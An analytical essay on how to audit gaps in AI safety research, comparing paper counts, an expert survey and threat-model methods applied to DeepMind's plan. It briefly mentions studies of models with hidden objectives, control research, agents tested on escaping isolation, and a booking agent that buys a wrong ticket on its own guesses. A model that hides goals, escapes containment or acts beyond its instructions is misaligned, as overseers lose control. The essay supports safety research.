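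The zero for multi-agent safety is partly a result of how the search was done. DeepMind had released Melting Pot, a set of tests for tendencies such as cooperation among several agents, and its staff had contributed to papers on norms and cooperation. The search missed this work because the first author worked elsewhere, DeepMind's website didn't link to the paper, or the title, like "Melting Pot 2.0", contained none of the search terms.

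Delaney cites four such papers from 2022 and 2023. If all four had counted, multi-agent safety would have had 4 of 84 papers, or about 5%, and overtaken both power-seeking and honest AI. Some of the four might not have qualified as safety research, and a wider search would probably have added papers to other categories too. Still, four more papers could move the category from last place to fifth, so its exact rank is unreliable. The count had already changed once because faults in the code had excluded some papers.

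Giving each paper one label can also hide relevant work. The human feedback category includes debate between two AI systems, which would fail if they colluded, so we might learn something about collusion from a good paper on debate. The robustness category includes protecting models against attacks by other AI systems. Neither kind of paper would count toward the multi-agent total.

The choice of categories probably matters more than the search. Delaney counted research that helps people build AI systems unlikely to cause large-scale harm through accidents or misuse. That excluded three other kinds of research:

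- fixing problems with systems already in use
- technical work that supports governance, such as making models harder to steal
- "systemic" safety, such as using AI to strengthen society's cyber defences.

Delaney lists these exclusions and says that every category except multi-agent safety is mainly about individual systems. A taxonomy can therefore have the same single-developer framing as the plans it is meant to check. This one had a row for multi-agent safety, which turned out to be empty, but no row for research on how to check whether a rival is keeping an agreement.

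### Did the forecast hold up?

Because companies keep some research private, Delaney also considered whether reputation, regulation and the chance to make better products would push companies towards each category.

For multi-agent safety, the first two incentives looked weak. When several AI systems cause an accident together, it is harder to know which developer to blame, and harder to assign legal duties, than when one system causes it. Rival developers might also need to test their systems together, which could raise antitrust concerns. The third incentive was stronger, since agents that cooperate well are more useful to customers.

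Delaney concluded that multi-agent safety, model organisms and safety by design might progress slowly without help from governments, charities or universities. Delaney hedged the forecast for multi-agent safety the most. Delaney expected the subject to become more relevant as companies built more autonomous agents, and noted that senior figures at Anthropic and DeepMind sat on the board of the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research in the area.

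Nobody seems to have repeated the count, so the only way to check the forecast is to look at individual publications. The forecast now looks too pessimistic about model organisms. In 2025, Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and had teams of investigators try to discover it, while OpenAI studied how training a model on wrong answers in one narrow subject could make it misbehave more widely. Delaney had allowed that Anthropic might continue this work against its apparent incentives, but OpenAI's interest is harder to reconcile with the forecast.

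DeepMind and Anthropic have both published work on the safety of groups of agents, but Anderson found hardly any multi-agent evaluations in system cards, and Anthropic's experiments used only its own models. This fits Delaney's analysis fairly well, because a developer benefits when its own agents work together and takes the blame when they don't. Developers have the least incentive to study how agents from different companies interact, and there still seems to be little published work on that.

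Control also had no papers in 2024. Delaney expected companies to take it up if outside researchers showed that it was promising, and by 2025 DeepMind's plan included it. A single developer can work on control using its own model, which may be why it entered a leading plan so soon. But two categories are too few to establish a pattern, and control also had the advantage that outside researchers had already published specific methods for developers to adapt.

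### Different rows, different gaps

Strauss and colleagues made a larger count that also covered what happens after a model's release. They started with 9,439 papers on generative AI, published between January 2020 and March 2025 by researchers at Delaney's three companies, Meta, Microsoft and six American universities. They used keywords and a language model to select the 1,178 papers on safety and reliability.

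Strauss and colleagues found that the companies' safety papers increasingly focused on alignment and testing before release, and that research on ethics and bias came mainly from universities. They described work on the safety of AI agents as "notably absent" from the companies' output, and found that the companies had consistently given policy and governance low priority.

A separate keyword search covered eight subjects that matter once people are using a model, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. It found 67 company papers and 217 university papers. Credit for each paper is divided among its authors' institutions, so a paper with four authors, two of them at OpenAI, counts as half a paper for OpenAI.

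Strauss and colleagues report that matching papers made up 4% of all company papers on generative AI and 6% of all university papers on it. Those totals include papers that have nothing to do with safety. Only 18% of the matching papers on finance and 26% of those on medicine counted as safety research, so the matches could include a paper on using a language model to analyse company accounts. The gap in safety research on these subjects may therefore be wider than the 4% and 6% figures suggest.

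The search included only papers that mentioned language models, transformers or a similar term, which could exclude work on cooperation between other kinds of agents. The data also omitted one of OpenAI's most influential papers, on training language models to follow instructions, which had about 13,000 citations. Strauss and colleagues noticed the omission themselves and found an earlier version of the paper in their data, with no citations recorded.

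Strauss and colleagues reused part of Delaney's data for Anthropic and OpenAI, so the two counts don't independently confirm that companies neglect AI agents. Anything missing from that data could be missing from both. The counts are more informative where they differ. Delaney's categories didn't cover what happens after a model's release, so they could not have shown a shortage of research on medical advice. Strauss and colleagues looked for that shortage and found it in the output of three of the same companies.

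### Six papers on collective safety

Very few papers appear to examine whether AI systems that are each safe are also safe together. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* found only six, though how small a share that is depends on how many papers it reviewed.

The study collected 3,555 papers, about half from AI safety and half from AI ethics. A language model scored how directly each paper engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two fields' concerns. Only 163 papers scored highly on either measure. A second model then grouped the ideas in those 163 papers into 15 themes.

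The rarest theme was that "individual safety does not establish collective safety", which includes collusion, coordination failures, and flaws that many systems share. It appeared in six of the 163 papers, just under 4%. A theme about races between developers appeared in about two dozen papers, or between 13.56% and 15.62% depending on how the papers engaged with the other field. Most of these papers agreed that competition weakens safety precautions, but they disagreed, mainly about whether developers and states could make credible, enforceable agreements.

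The count of six therefore doesn't cover the whole field, because the other 3,400 or so papers never went through the analysis of themes. Some of those must discuss multi-agent safety, since the study lists collusion between agents among the concerns found mostly in safety papers. The figure does suggest that researchers who draw on both fields rarely take up the question. That may be a missed opportunity, because safety researchers worry that individually aligned systems could interact badly, and ethics researchers worry that systems built from the same components could all fail in the same way. A hospital that relied on several AI products would want to know about both risks.

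The figure also depends heavily on the language models' judgement. The researchers didn't check the themes against an independent reading. They did check the earlier scores on 272 papers, using a measure of agreement on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Agreement between their scores and the model's was initially modest, at 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for combining the fields' concerns. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after the researchers read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores. These changes may have corrected mistakes, but the researchers could also have been swayed by the model's scores, so the later figures are weaker evidence than a fresh check would be.

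### What do experts worry about?

Besides counting papers, researchers can survey experts about what they fear. Between September and November 2025, Saeri and colleagues ran a Delphi study with 272 experts from 37 countries. In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions over several rounds. Between rounds, they see one another's anonymous answers and reasons, and can revise their own.

For each risk in their area of expertise, the experts divided 100 points between five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or losses of more than $100 billion. They did this twice, first assuming that companies and governments would carry on as they were, and then assuming that they would take practical, cost-effective steps to reduce the risks. The table shows the five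 risks with the highest average severity under the first assumption.

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, no new steps | Chance of catastrophe, practical steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5% to 10% |

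Two of the five risks that the experts rated most severe, competitive dynamics and power centralisation, involve many actors and barely feature in a typical developer's technical plan. Multi-agent risks were not in the top five, so their average severity was no higher than 3.44. But the experts gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, even if practical steps are taken.

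The figure for competitive dynamics falls from 16.6% to 7% in the second scenario, which assumes that companies and governments make an effort to reduce the risks. The drop shows how much the experts thought cooperation would help if it happened. It doesn't show that races are fairly easy to fix, because getting rivals to cooperate is the hardest part of stopping one.

Power centralisation, inequality and unemployment, and environmental harm all stayed above 10% in that scenario. Many experts attribute this to forces such as economies of scale in computing and the way commercial power turns into political power. Saeri and colleagues conclude that safeguards on a model can't resolve such problems, which need competition policy and labour protections instead. DeepMind's reason for leaving structural risks out of its plan is similar, but the experts here consider some of those risks among the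 most serious.

The probabilities may be too high. Some of the experts volunteered for the survey, and volunteers may be more worried about AI risk than their colleagues. Earlier research has also found that specialists give higher probabilities to extreme events than people with a good forecasting record do.

Comparisons between the risks should be more reliable than the probabilities, but a particularly pessimistic group of experts could have raised the ranking of its own subject, because not every expert rated every risk (each had between 34 and 163 raters). Saeri and colleagues avoided this problem in one question, which asked all the experts to choose the three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of experts, and power centralisation came second with 23.5%. Competitive dynamics wasn't in the top five. The case for prioritising power centralisation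 is therefore stronger than the case for prioritising competitive dynamics, although the two had almost the same severity score.

### Does research follow concern?

None of the paper counts uses the repository's 24 subdomains, so they can be matched with the experts' ratings only roughly.

| Risk | Experts' severity score | Closest paper counts |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 9 of 80 company safety papers were on safety evaluations (Delaney) |
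| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | About 24 of 163 papers that engaged with both safety and ethics (*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*) |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | None |
| False information | 3.44 | 24 company papers on accuracy and 8 on misinformation, out of 1,527 on generative AI (Strauss and colleagues) |
| Multi-agent risks | 3.44 or lower | 0 of 80 company safety papers (Delaney); 6 of the same 163 papers |

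The totals in the last column differ too much to rank the rows by percentage, but the table does show what these studies left unmeasured. Dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics have the same severity score, but only dangerous capabilities had a category in Delaney's count of company research. None of the studies gives a usable number for power centralisation. An auditor should record that number as unknown rather than zero, because the data are missing.

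A better audit would sort one large set of papers into the repository's 24 subdomains and allow each paper several labels, so that a paper on collusion in debate could count under both alignment and multi-agent risks. Repeating the audit every year with the same rules would show whether a neglected area was catching up. If a new category were added, older papers would need to be checked against it too. Otherwise, research in that area would seem to begin in the year the category was named.

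Auditors can also use lists of research priorities to help choose their rows. The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, which first appeared in 2025, came out of a meeting of researchers from several countries and isn't tied to any one developer. It divides technical research into building trustworthy systems, assessing their risks, and monitoring and intervening after deployment. The third area includes the wider AI ecosystem and society's resilience, so it would give an auditor a category for defences against other people's models. The list covers what researchers should work on, so an auditor would still have to find out how much of that work exists.

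Even a very good count would miss research that companies don't publish. Delaney thinks companies are especially likely to withhold robustness research, because publishing a defence can help attackers get around it. Strauss and colleagues found signs that companies and universities published less on generative AI in 2024 than in 2023. The fall was particularly steep at DeepMind, which may have been holding back papers for competitive reasons. A drop in papers on a topic can therefore mean that researchers have lost interest or that their employer has stopped letting them publish. OpenAI's test of whether teams of its agents could break out of isolation is publicly known only because the company chose to describe it.

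The number of papers also doesn't measure how much research an area needs. One reliable method for checking a rival's training run might do more to slow a race than 30 papers on why races are dangerous. Saeri and colleagues asked how severe each risk was and who should be responsible for it, but not which remedies would work. If the best remedy for a race is a treaty, the missing work might be designing inspections, training inspectors or drafting the text, and only some of that would appear in safety papers. To find such gaps, an auditor has to ask how each harm could happen and who could stop it.

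## What do audits that start from threats and actors find?

A threat-model-based audit starts from ways harm could happen and asks who could prevent each one. The auditor takes five steps:

1. Name a harm.
2. Trace the ways it could happen.
3. List everyone who could interrupt each of them.
4. Write down what each of these people or organisations would have to do, and what research they would need first.
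5. Mark the harms that none of them could stop alone.

In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped more than $1 trillion off the US stock market in minutes. People stepped in afterwards and reversed the damage. One trading firm's safety plan would probably contain only a cap on its own algorithm's orders. The cap could help prevent another crash, but other firms' algorithms might keep selling. An exchange could halt trading, though traders might move to another exchange. A regulator could make all the exchanges halt together, but it would need research on how to tell a crash from an ordinary fall within seconds.

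Three published methods help with different parts of this work.

### Who is accountable?

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) classifies large-scale harms with up to five questions about the people who created the AI. The auditor stops at the first "no".

| Question | Type of harm if the answer is no | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Is one unified group mainly accountable for creating the technology? | Diffusion of responsibility | The flash crash |
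| Did the creators expect a major impact on society? | Bigger than expected | Hate speech that a company generated to test its filters leaks online |
| Did they expect a substantial risk? | Worse than expected | An email assistant gradually teaches its users to distrust each other |
| Did they intend harm? | Wilful indifference | A company ignores its employees' warnings because the product is profitable |
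| Were they mainly acting for a state? | Criminal weaponisation | Criminals make delivery drones carry explosives |

If all five answers are yes, the harm counts as state weaponisation.

Every harm fits somewhere in Critch and Russell's classification because each question used to sort them has only two answers. They borrowed this approach from fault tree analysis, which engineers use to check that they have covered every way a system could fail. They admit that covering everything doesn't make a classification useful, since you could also sort harms by whether they happened on a prime-numbered day of the month. Sorting by accountability is more useful because it suggests where to look for a remedy. If one company ignored a warning, a regulator can act against that company. After a flash crash there may be no such company, so Critch and Russell want new rules for all the participants and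 an institution that can see how their systems interact. They suggest several bodies that could run it, including a government agency, an international charity or a professional body, but don't choose one.

Multi-agent accidents and gradual disempowerment mostly belong under diffusion of responsibility. A race between developers could go there too, or under wilful indifference if a company knowingly releases a dangerous model to stay ahead.

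Misuse of open-weight models is harder to classify. If a ransomware gang uses a model that someone else built, the model's developer didn't intend harm, so the answers to the questions rule out criminal weaponisation. But Critch and Russell's discussion of criminal weaponisation includes criminals who alter other people's systems. An auditor could avoid the problem by asking the questions twice, once about the developer and once about the gang.

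*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that TASRA doesn't record whether people help to cause a catastrophe, or how many. That would be worth adding, because anyone whose help is necessary could refuse. More people have the chance to stop a coup that needs 2,000 soldiers than one that needs 20 engineers.

### Who controls what?

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a safety engineering method that looks for accidents in which every part works as its designers intended. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives an example from Washington state, where a rental company fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled them if they moved with the engine off. Movement on a ferry set off the device, and the ferry system came to a standstill until tow trucks could remove the cars. Testing the cars and the ferries separately would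 not have revealed the problem.

Leveson and Thomas treat safety as something somebody has to control. If every airline chose its own times and routes, too many planes might try to land at Heathrow at 5 pm, so air traffic control manages them all. An auditor who uses STPA therefore looks for a missing controller as well as a faulty one.

The analysis has four steps. The analyst defines the losses to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them, then draws a diagram of who controls what and the information they get back. Next, the analyst looks for control actions that could be unsafe, and finally for reasons they might happen. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) lists four ways an action can be unsafe. The table applies them to an exchange that can halt trading during a crash.

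| Problem | What happens | Possible reason |
|---|---|---|
| The exchange doesn't halt trading | Prices keep falling | Nobody set a limit for that share |
| It halts trading unnecessarily | Investors can't sell after an ordinary fall | The limit is too strict |
| It halts trading at the wrong time | Most of the damage is already done | Its price data arrive late |
| It halts trading for the wrong length of time | Trading restarts and the crash continues | It can't tell what the trading agents will do next |

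Thomas (2020) turns unsafe actions like these into requirements, such as rules for when a controller must or must not give a command. Some of the requirements also show where research is missing. The last row, for example, requires a way to predict how a group of trading agents will behave when a market reopens.

Researchers have started to apply these methods to AI developers. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, used published safety frameworks, system cards and laws to describe a generic frontier developer. They then used a relative of STPA designed for early plans to check whether the description was complete. They found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. Four tasks had no named owner:

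- keeping the rules on access up to date
- assessing catastrophic risk and summarising it each quarter
- pausing or restricting a system
- reporting incidents.

The documents named someone who could widen a model's deployment but nobody who could narrow it. Carlucci and colleagues stress that companies may have assigned these jobs internally without saying so. Their generic developer also combines several companies' documents, so a particular company might not have all these gaps. Checking whether a plan assigns each job to someone is still useful, because a safeguard may not work when it's needed if nobody is responsible for using it.

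Both studies leave out much of what a single-developer plan misses. Carlucci and colleagues analyse what happens inside one developer, and Barrett and colleagues have not yet fully covered systems with several AI agents or no single controller. The air traffic example shows that the method can cover more than this if analysts choose a wider scope.

### Where does one organisation's control end?

The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources published a framework in August 2026 that sorts groups of AI agents by who governs them. Researchers at the Gradient Institute wrote it for the department.

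| Tier | Who governs the agents | Who can act on a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation | That organisation |
| Federated governance | Several organisations under shared rules | Each organisation, and whoever runs the shared system |
| Open environments | No central authority | Each organisation for its own agents, with collective action for the rest |

The same fix can require different people in each tier. In one of the report's examples, an employee asks a company chatbot to arrange a trip to Sydney. The chatbot passes the request in ordinary prose to a booking agent, which guesses the missing details and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. If the agents used a fixed form, the booking agent would detect the blank fields and ask for the missing details. A company can introduce this form for its own agents. If the booking agent belonged to an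 airline, the two companies would have to agree on the form, and agents that meet on the open web would need a public standard.

An organisation can misjudge which tier it is in. For example, a shop might assume that its customer service agent talks only to people, but some customers may send their own agents. The shop then has, without changing anything itself, a multi-agent system that it only partly governs.

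The framework also distinguishes between controls that prevent a failure, controls that limit the damage, and the shared infrastructure both depend on, such as logs and proof of an agent's identity. This distinction helps with step 4 of the audit, because two organisations might each have a good plan for tracing faults but no common record to trace them with. For risks that no existing organisation can handle, the report describes what is missing.

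Its scope is narrower than the other two methods'. It covers only agents built on language models and assumes that an organisation governs at least one of the agents. It doesn't examine cases where people break the rules they agreed to, so an auditor would need another method for coups or treaty violations. The companies consulted in 2026 rarely linked agents on purpose, so some of the risks in the higher tiers are still mostly in the future.

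### Sixteen frameworks and 193 threats

In March 2026, Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty scored 16 security frameworks against 193 threats to groups of AI agents in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*. The paper responded to a request for information from NIST, the US standards institute. The frameworks included MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attackers' methods, and NIST's own guide to managing AI risk.

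Nguyen and colleagues first wrote an 86-chapter description of how companies build and run these systems. They then prompted a generative AI model to look for threats to each part and explain why each threat differed from the threats to a single model. This produced about 1,700 candidates. A professional with an NVIDIA certification in AI agents reviewed them, and the team revised or removed those that were redundant, inaccurate or out of scope. The final list had 193 main threats in nine categories.

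One threat involves approval requests that go through automatically if nobody answers. An attacker could submit a dangerous request on a Friday evening with a two-hour limit, and the system would carry it out before anyone returns to work. Groups of agents make this worse when they send requests to several reviewers, because each reviewer may assume someone else is checking.

Nguyen and colleagues scored each framework against every threat on a three-point scale, for a total of 3,088 scores. They expected an average of at least 2. The weakest category was non-determinism, averaging 1.231 across the 16 frameworks. This category covers problems that arise because agents can act differently when given the same task twice, so a system that passes a test may fail later. Data leakage was the second weakest, at 1.340. Five threats were not covered by any framework.

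The OWASP Agentic Security Initiative, from a group that publishes software security guidance, had the highest overall coverage, at 65.3%. It also did best on system design, but a toolkit from the US Defense Department's AI office did better on development and operation. A company that used only the OWASP initiative could therefore miss useful advice on running its agents.

Nguyen and colleagues also report that no framework covered a majority of any category. That seems to contradict the 65.3%, because a framework can't cover most threats overall while covering less than half of every category. A possible explanation is that they divided OWASP's average score by the maximum of 3. Its average would then be about 1.96, just under the expected minimum. But if scores run from 1 to 3, a framework that ignored every threat would still get 33%. Counting that as zero instead, OWASP would get

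(1.96 − 1) ÷ (3 − 1) = 48%

and the average framework would get about 12% for non-determinism and 17% for data leakage. This is only a guess, and it fits the claim about majorities only if OWASP scored close to 2 in nearly every category.

Using AI to find threats also affects the results. A model can work through 86 chapters much faster than a committee, but it may favour threats that people have already written about, and a single reviewer might miss some of the same threats it does. The list also has overlapping entries, including two about tools that run unseen when a user accepts a suggestion, so a framework that ignored this problem could lose points for it twice. The broad finding that existing frameworks cover these threats poorly is probably more reliable than the exact percentages.

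The scores show whether a framework addresses a threat, but not who could stop it or whether the recommended control works. Someone could start with the five uncovered threats and carry out the remaining audit steps for each.

### Auditing DeepMind's plan again

An auditor who reviews Google DeepMind's 2025 plan this way starts from harms instead of the plan's steps. The table gives one example path for each of the four areas that an audit based on the plan's steps can miss.

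| Area | Path to harm | Who could interrupt it | What the plan supplies | Missing research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-agent safety | Hospitals' purchasing agents see that a drug is running low and all order extra, so some hospitals get none | Hospitals, suppliers, the agents' developers, a health regulator | Monitoring of DeepMind's own models | Tests that mix different developers' agents, and early signs of panic buying |
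| Coordination between developers | A developer hears that a rival is about to release a model, so it cuts its own safety tests short | Both developers, outside evaluators, regulators | Tests worth running, and support for shared standards | A way to prove that a developer finished its tests without revealing what its model can do |
| Gradual disempowerment | A welfare office lets AI decide claims and stops hiring caseworkers, until nobody there can tell when it is wrong | The city council, the office's managers, an ombudsman, the courts | Methods for making a model do what the office wants | How much practice caseworkers need to keep their judgement |
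| Misuse of other people's systems | Criminals use an open-weight model to attack a water company through a software flaw that it hasn't repaired | The model's developer, the software maker, the water company, the government | AI that helps to find and repair flaws | Ways to install repairs without interrupting the water supply |

In the drug example, monitoring each agent would probably reveal nothing wrong, because a hospital that expects a shortage has a good reason to order more. Hospitals could use agents from different developers to make it less likely that they all rush to order at once, but those agents might still make the same mistakes. The Australian report cites a study of more than 350 language models, which found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. A supplier could ration its own stock, but the agents might then rush to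 order from other suppliers. A health regulator could ration the drug across the whole country.

DeepMind couldn't stop any of these four harms alone, but someone else could stop three of them. The regulator could ration the drug, the council could keep enough caseworkers, and the water company could install the repair. Only the race between developers clearly requires an agreement, at least if the developers are in different countries. An auditor who put everything outside the plan into one row called "structural risks" might conclude that none of it could be addressed without a treaty.

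Audits that start from threats and actors also identify missing research more specifically than a taxonomy row such as "competitive dynamics" does. An auditor who traced the path in the table would notice if no paper on races explained how to prove that a test was complete.

With only one path for each area, the example can't show which of the four most needs money.

### Missing threats and long lists

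An auditor has to think of a threat before tracing it. Barrett and colleagues know of no method that guarantees finding every hazard. TASRA has a category for any harm without a single accountable group, but the auditor still has to identify the harms that belong in it.

Consulting more people can help an audit find more hazards. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) examines software that helps caseworkers in a Dutch city decide who can receive welfare benefits. The city describes the software in a public register. Eight people from the city government, civil society organisations and ombudsmen's offices helped to map how the system worked. Their contributions revealed hazards that the register alone did not, including wrongly denied benefits and people having no way to contest a bad decision. The group was small and included people who represent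 claimants, but no claimants. An auditor of the welfare office in the earlier table should probably talk to claimants as well as their representatives.

A thorough audit also produces a very long list. Ten harms with five paths each, six actors per path and four ways for each actor's control to go wrong would make 1,200 entries. Carlucci and colleagues deliberately didn't rank theirs, because the public has no data on how often such failures happen inside AI companies. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) explains that the theory behind STPA was partly meant to avoid relying on probabilities that nobody can estimate well. Doing without probabilities makes a new technology easier to analyse, but a funder with money for ten projects still has to choose between 1,200 entries. The paper also leaves open whether the theory will be as useful for AI as it has been elsewhere.

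Auditors can disagree about where a system ends. Carlucci and colleagues left society out of the system they analyzed because they thought a wider analysis would be too diffuse to produce usable requirements. That is reasonable for improving one company's safeguards, but it would exclude most of the actors in the earlier table. Carlucci and colleagues also say that different analysts would plausibly draw different diagrams from the same documents. de Troya and colleagues add that politics shapes such an analysis, since somebody decides whose losses count. For example, a welfare office might list overpayments as the main harm, while claimants would list missed rent.

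The people on the list may also have no reason to act. Suppose installing the repair would cost the water company $200,000 in lost service but prevent, on average, $50,000 in losses to the company and $2 million in losses to its customers. The repair is worthwhile overall, but the company would lose $150,000 by installing it, and listing the company in the table doesn't change that. The auditor should record who pays and who benefits, then add someone who could change the incentive, such as a regulator that fines the company or a government that pays for the work.

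Actors also need authority and information. An ombudsman might want to stop the welfare office from losing its last caseworkers but have no power over hiring. A health regulator might have the power to ration drugs but learn about the shortage a week too late. The list should therefore record whether each actor has the power to intervene, whether they will know when to, and why they would.

### Choosing and combining audits

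Nobody appears to have tried all three kinds of audit on the same research field, so the comparison below is a judgement based on how each kind works.

| | Plan-anchored | Taxonomy-based | Threat-model-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the list comes from | A developer's safety plan | Categories of risk or research | Ways harm could happen |
| What it catches best | Research that a developer needs soon | Whole subjects with little work | Specific missing controls and who could supply them |
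| What it tends to miss | Harms outside the plan | Subjects without a category, and links between categories | Threats that nobody imagined |
| Main cost | Breaking the plan into research topics | Sorting a large number of papers | Experts' time on every path |

Threat-based audits probably cost the most per topic. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) says cost, rather than doubts about its value, limits the use of STPA. Leveson and Thomas report that STPA takes much less time and money than older methods such as fault tree analysis. Both claims could be true, because a cheaper method can still be expensive, but neither shows how the cost compares with counting papers. AI could reduce the cost by suggesting threats, as it did for Nguyen and colleagues, but people would still have to check them.

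An audit could use a taxonomy to decide where to look closely. Suppose a team needs three weeks to trace the threats in one subdomain of the MIT repository. Covering all 24 would take 72 weeks, but five would take 15. The team could choose four that experts consider severe and that have little published research, then pick the fifth at random in case the experts have overlooked something.

For each path, the team would list the actors and the research they need, then search for existing work on those exact topics. The team would send each developer the tasks that developer could do, and the developer could compare them with its own safety plan and explain any it declined to add. The team would send the remaining tasks to the regulators, suppliers and other organisations on the list, and note any task that nobody had accepted.

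The team should also learn from real accidents. After an incident like the attack on Hugging Face, it could check whether anyone had already traced the path that led to it. If someone had, the team could find out why none of the people who could have interrupted it did. If nobody had, the team could add the path and look for similar ones, such as one in which agents share a code repository instead of a message board.
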